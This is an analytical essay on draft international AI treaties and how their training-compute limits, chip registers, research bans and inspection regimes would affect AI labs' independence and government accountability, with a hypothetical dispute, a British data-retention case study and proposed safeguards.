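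Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, and companies that obey a compulsory rule have a much stronger antitrust defence than those that agree privately to slow down. Labs that want a common limit therefore have a legal reason to prefer regulation to a private pact. Under a waiver, the government would instead give up some of its power over the labs and let them write the terms for one another.

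## Draft AI agreements: what they would do to lab independence and accountability

The declarations that governments signed between 2023 and 2026 gave officials no new power over any lab. Researchers have drafted agreements that would grant such power. The details of these drafts matter because an official who has some other quarrel with a lab could also use the powers that a government needs to prevent a catastrophe.

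### The powers

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Its four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building AI far beyond human ability under present conditions. They call the text illustrative, say they are not well versed in international law, and accept that no government is ready to sign it. Some of its gaps may therefore exist because the draft is unfinished.

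The draft limits the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Labs could keep selling their existing models but could not train larger ones.

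Any group of chips more powerful than those sixteen would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to an international technical body. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, and nobody could move AI chips without the body's approval. Companies could still own their chips, but one possible inspection method is a remote switch that would let the United States and China turn chips off if they could not verify how a company was using them.

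The limits on research would intrude most on a lab's work. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in four years a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. Governments would have to either police ever smaller computers or restrict research into better methods, and the drafters chose to restrict the research. Each state would have to punish banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Inspectors could interview people who used to do such work and track their jobs and whereabouts.

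In the United States, a ban on publishing would be subject to the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. The drafters cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. They acknowledge that the courts never settled whether this was constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

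Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a lighter, conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a computing-power threshold and examine every model above it during development. If a lab could not convince them that its model posed no unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the lab pause. Accredited private firms could audit the lab's security and management.

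Belfield describes four institutions that could grow step by step over years or decades. Domestic regulators would begin by requiring notice of large training runs and might later require approval for each run and release. An international agency would harmonise these rules and check compliance. Under a chip agreement, countries outside the system could not import the most advanced chips, and governments could also deny them to a company that refused oversight. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together.

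| | November 2025 draft | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Pause if safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Notice first, perhaps approval of each large run later |
| Chips | Register of clusters; approval for every transfer | Reports on sales and on cloud customers | Register of advanced chips; access depends on compliance |
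| Research | Ban on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | No ban | No ban |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese officials, with a technical body coordinating | Safety institutes, private auditors and perhaps an international body | Regulators and outside auditors, later an international agency |
| Appeal for a lab | None | None | None described |
| What the public learns | Whatever the technical body's head decides to release | Not specified | Companies' safety policies and probably edited test results |
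| End of the powers | No end date; a state can leave after 12 months' notice | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who controls the inspectors

Under the November draft, an executive council governs the agreement. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. They jointly appoint the body's director-general, whom they can also recall.

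This arrangement makes the agreement much stricter with companies than with the two governments. A government needs the council's unanimous consent to inspect a site it suspects another country of hiding, so the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, but an American lab could not block an inspector. The lab would also start any dispute at a disadvantage, because unauthorised development above the limits is presumed under the agreement to be aimed at superintelligence. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, which might make a run illegal after a lab had planned and paid for it.

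*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely than the November draft. Its council has fifteen members, ten of them elected, and a majority can order an inspection of a suspected site. Under the November draft, an inspector can stop a training run by doing nothing, but this treaty lets a proposed run go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time. Governments can appeal against excessive delays, but labs cannot.

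The conditional treaty relies on safety institutes, which are mostly part of the executive. Britain's belongs to a government department, and the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the Commerce Department. Much would depend on their judgement because the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A lab and an institute could disagree in good faith about the same results, and the institute's reading would prevail.

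### A lab refuses

Suppose the United States has joined an agreement like the November draft and Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. A lab sells a model to the government but forbids its use for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did.

1. A defence official asks the lab to drop the restriction. Nothing in the agreement deals with surveillance or obliges a lab to serve any customer.
2. The lab refuses.
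3. The lab has also applied to retrain the model to fix security flaws, using 5 × 10²² operations. This is half the limit for retraining but enough to need written approval. The American inspector does not sign. The agreement sets no deadline, and it does not list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse.
4. The official tells Congress that the country's international obligations require caution, and lets the lab know that approvals would come faster if it were more helpful.
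5. The lab looks for somewhere to complain. Only governments can bring disputes under the agreement, and China has no reason to help an American competitor. The lab has to rely on American law.

The official's demand has nothing to do with superintelligence, but the agreement has given the government an approval it can withhold. Some writers on AI policy call this kind of control "soft nationalisation", in which shareholders still own a company but the government steers its main decisions through licences, contracts and informal pressure. The agreement does not let an official order a lab to do anything for the military, but a lab that needs official approval several times a year may come to treat requests as orders.

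The government would have a much better case if the lab had started a banned training run and refused to stop. The lab would then lose only the independence the agreement was meant to remove, and the official would be using the power for its stated purpose.

An independent regulator would make the surveillance demand harder to enforce. Congress could put a commission in charge of the approvals and forbid other departments to intervene in individual cases. The defence official would then have to persuade people who had no stake in the surveillance contract. But the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads since 2020, so a statute may not be enough to keep the commission independent. Even a commission independent of the president might grow close to the labs, because it would depend on them for technical knowledge.

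The lab could challenge the inspector's decision in court. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and an agency that gives no reasons usually loses. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into suppressing speech they dislike. The lab could argue that the inspector was punishing it for its public stand on surveillance, much as Anthropic argued over one of its designations. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and they might treat a treaty inspector's decision as a matter of foreign policy unless Congress had told them to review it. Even if the lab won, the court might only send the application back for a new decision after months of delay, and no American court could make the Chinese inspector sign.

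A security exemption could help the official. The November draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, and the technical body may exempt activities that its director-general considers safe. If American officials decided which facilities were sensitive, they could offer that status to a competitor that accepted surveillance work. The competitor would then have fewer foreign inspectors on its premises than the lab that refused. The conditional treaty would make such favours harder to grant, because it would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

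Secrecy would make any of these abuses hard to prove. The lab could not show that the inspector had treated it worse than a competitor without seeing the competitor's results. Under the November draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. The body can tell the public only if the director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, a condition that unfair treatment of one lab would not meet. Some secrecy is reasonable because applications contain training code and data, but the government could keep those confidential and still publish each decision with its date and reasons.

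### Private power and state power

Supporters of strong agreements are more worried about the power labs already have. Belfield argues that a private company at the frontier could make decisions affecting all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. Competitors and investors push it to release models quickly, and other people bear some of the harm if the models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report the concern that developers who test their own products have a conflict of interest. Labs answer to shareholders and customers, but most people who would suffer from a disaster don't belong to either group. A treaty would give officials the right to examine and stop a lab's work, and voters can at least remove the politicians who appoint those officials.

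Opponents fear that an executive would use the same powers to direct labs, favour some of them or bypass the legislature. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator on practical and political grounds. Ball would let labs choose among private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. A lab that met its certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

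Under this system, a lab that had fallen out with one certifier could go to another, so officials would find it harder to punish the lab. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. The scheme is voluntary, however, so it could not stop a reckless lab that stayed out, and stopping such a lab is the main purpose of the treaties.

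Belfield takes both fears seriously and ranks three ways of running a frontier project. A private company ranks worst for legitimacy, safety and security. A project run by one national government is the most secure but ranks worst for risk of misuse, because it would concentrate power and could undermine democracy. The American-led partnership of allies ranks best on most counts, including misuse, but is the least feasible. These rankings are Belfield's judgements. Labs would also lose much of their independence under the partnership, since the plan is eventually to fold the remaining projects into it. Several governments might restrain one another, but a lab that disagreed with all of them would have no alternative to the partnership.

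Part of the disagreement is about what would happen without a treaty. The American government restricted Anthropic in 2026 under export control and supplier security laws, so the executive can already act against a lab without a treaty. A lab might be better protected under a treaty if the statute implementing it listed the grounds for stopping a model and barred the government from using other laws to do so. If Congress instead added the new powers to the old ones, an official in a dispute with a lab would have one more way to apply pressure.

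### Policy laundering

The fear that governments will bypass their legislatures predates the debate about AI. In 2004 Ian Hosein, a privacy researcher at the London School of Economics, described how governments expanded surveillance through policy laundering, in which a government takes a rule from an international body and presents it at home as a requirement. The same technique gives a government leverage over firms, but critics object when the government also uses it to overcome opposition in its own parliament.

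British law on communications records is a well-documented case. After the attacks of September 2001, the government wanted telephone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom. The act Parliament passed that year relied on a voluntary code, with a reserve power to make it compulsory. In 2004 Britain, France, Ireland and Sweden proposed a compulsory European rule. Britain pushed for one again in 2005, while it held the EU's rotating presidency and shortly after bombers attacked London. A 2006 EU directive required companies to keep the records for six months to two years. British ministers implemented it through regulations, which Parliament could approve or reject but not amend.

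The government wanted the measure, but companies objected to the cost and civil liberties groups objected to the intrusion. The directive's effect on the outcome is less certain, because ministers could have tried to use the reserve power and the bombings might have persuaded Parliament anyway.

A legislature did have a say in the directive, since the elected European Parliament had approved it in public by 378 votes to 197. But the vote came less than three months after the European Commission published its proposal, and legislators in London could not change the rule they received. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive because it interfered too much with privacy. That July the British Parliament passed an emergency act, in about a week, to keep the records rule, so the government retained this power over companies after the international obligation that introduced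 it had ended.

The conditional treaty would also allow the kind of policy laundering between agencies that Cheung describes, because safety institutes would set and revise the threshold themselves. If the American institute wanted a lower threshold and the Defense Department did not, the institute could agree on the lower figure with its counterparts in Britain and Japan, then argue in Washington that the United States should not be the only country that doesn't use it. Congress might never learn that the two agencies had disagreed.

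Supporters of a treaty reply that open ratification would address this criticism. The Senate would have to approve the text, and both chambers of Congress would have to pass the statute that applied it to labs. This process would be more public than the one that produced the bank accords.

The reply is convincing for the original text but not for later amendments. Under the November draft, amendments take effect once the members of the executive council agree, so the American and Chinese governments could rewrite the agreement without asking anyone else. Given the ruling on methyl bromide, a court would probably not treat such an amendment as American law, but the executive branch could still cite the amendment as an obligation. The Senate could address this by making its consent to the agreement conditional on a new vote for every amendment.

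### The same text in China

The November draft requires each country to create or empower an agency that can punish banned research. In the United States, the agency would work under a statute, and judges and congressional committees could question it. China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It has no independence from the leadership, and a company has little hope of defeating it in court. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. DiDi complied, and a year later it accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion.

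A Chinese lab would therefore be unlikely to refuse an official's demand in public, and the official would not need a treaty to insist. The agreement would take less independence from a Chinese lab, which has less to begin with. It could do more for the accountability of the Chinese state, which would have to admit foreign inspectors who did not answer to the Party. That accountability would be limited, because although the draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, the Chinese government might have to protect people who had accused it.

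The difference could also cause trouble between the two countries. An American judge might suspend an order to stop training, and China could see the delay as a breach. American officials would have little reason to trust a finding by a Chinese agency that cannot contradict its leaders. That is one reason the drafters put inspectors from both countries in the same building. Chinese ministries compete with each other and local governments protect local companies, but while these rivalries give a lab supporters within the government, they do not give it legal rights.

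### How the powers would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only had rules for individual countries that wanted to leave.

Finke proposes that limits on AI should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which governments could relax them. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would give a member time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

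The November draft sets no end date for the powers and makes leaving much harder. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, so a president could not free American labs from the agreement without first depriving them of those clusters.

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not they had reduced the danger it was meant to measure. Other people might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe to develop. If the condition were a period without serious accidents, for example, someone could deliberately cause an accident. Officials who had learned to use approvals as a bargaining tool would also have a reason to delay relaxing the limits.

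Finke encourages labs to develop their existing conditions for releasing models into ones that a treaty could use. The labs know the technology best, but banks had the same advantage when regulators let them estimate their own risks. A fixed term avoids relying on the labs' judgment, though labs can prepare for the end date and time their lobbying to it. Governments must also defend the powers again when the term ends. Under Finke's plan, however, governments decide whether to extend the term, so a legislature would vote only if its own law required it.

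### Safeguards

The refusal scenario and the British case suggest what a statute or treaty would need in order to control labs without giving officials unchecked power over them.

1. People outside the departments that buy from labs should appoint the inspectors. None of the drafts requires this.
2. Inspectors should have a deadline and give written reasons for every refusal. The draft on the book's website has a 30-day default, while the November draft has no deadline.
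3. Labs should be able to appeal to a court or tribunal. The drafts provide no such appeal, although the American law on chemical inspections gives companies warrants and compensation for leaked secrets.
4. Officials should not be able to use an approval to obtain something unrelated. The November draft forbids governments to use military action against AI projects as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, but it has no similar rule to protect companies.
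5. Any exemption should be open to all labs on the same published terms. The conditional treaty goes some way towards this by refusing a special exemption for an international research institute.
6. Employees should be able to report abuse. The November draft cancels contracts that stop them from reporting violations and offers them asylum, but this covers breaches of the agreement and threats of extinction. It would not clearly cover an inspector who misused the power to approve training.
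7. Legislatures should vote on amendments and extensions. The drafts leave these decisions to governments or to the bodies they appoint.

These safeguards take time, and the November text raises the concern that AI may move too fast for slow procedures. It gives a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A statute could address this concern by letting an order to stop training take effect immediately and giving the lab a hearing within two weeks. A mistaken order would lose the lab two weeks of work. An official who wanted to punish the lab would have those two weeks to find a reason that a judge would accept.
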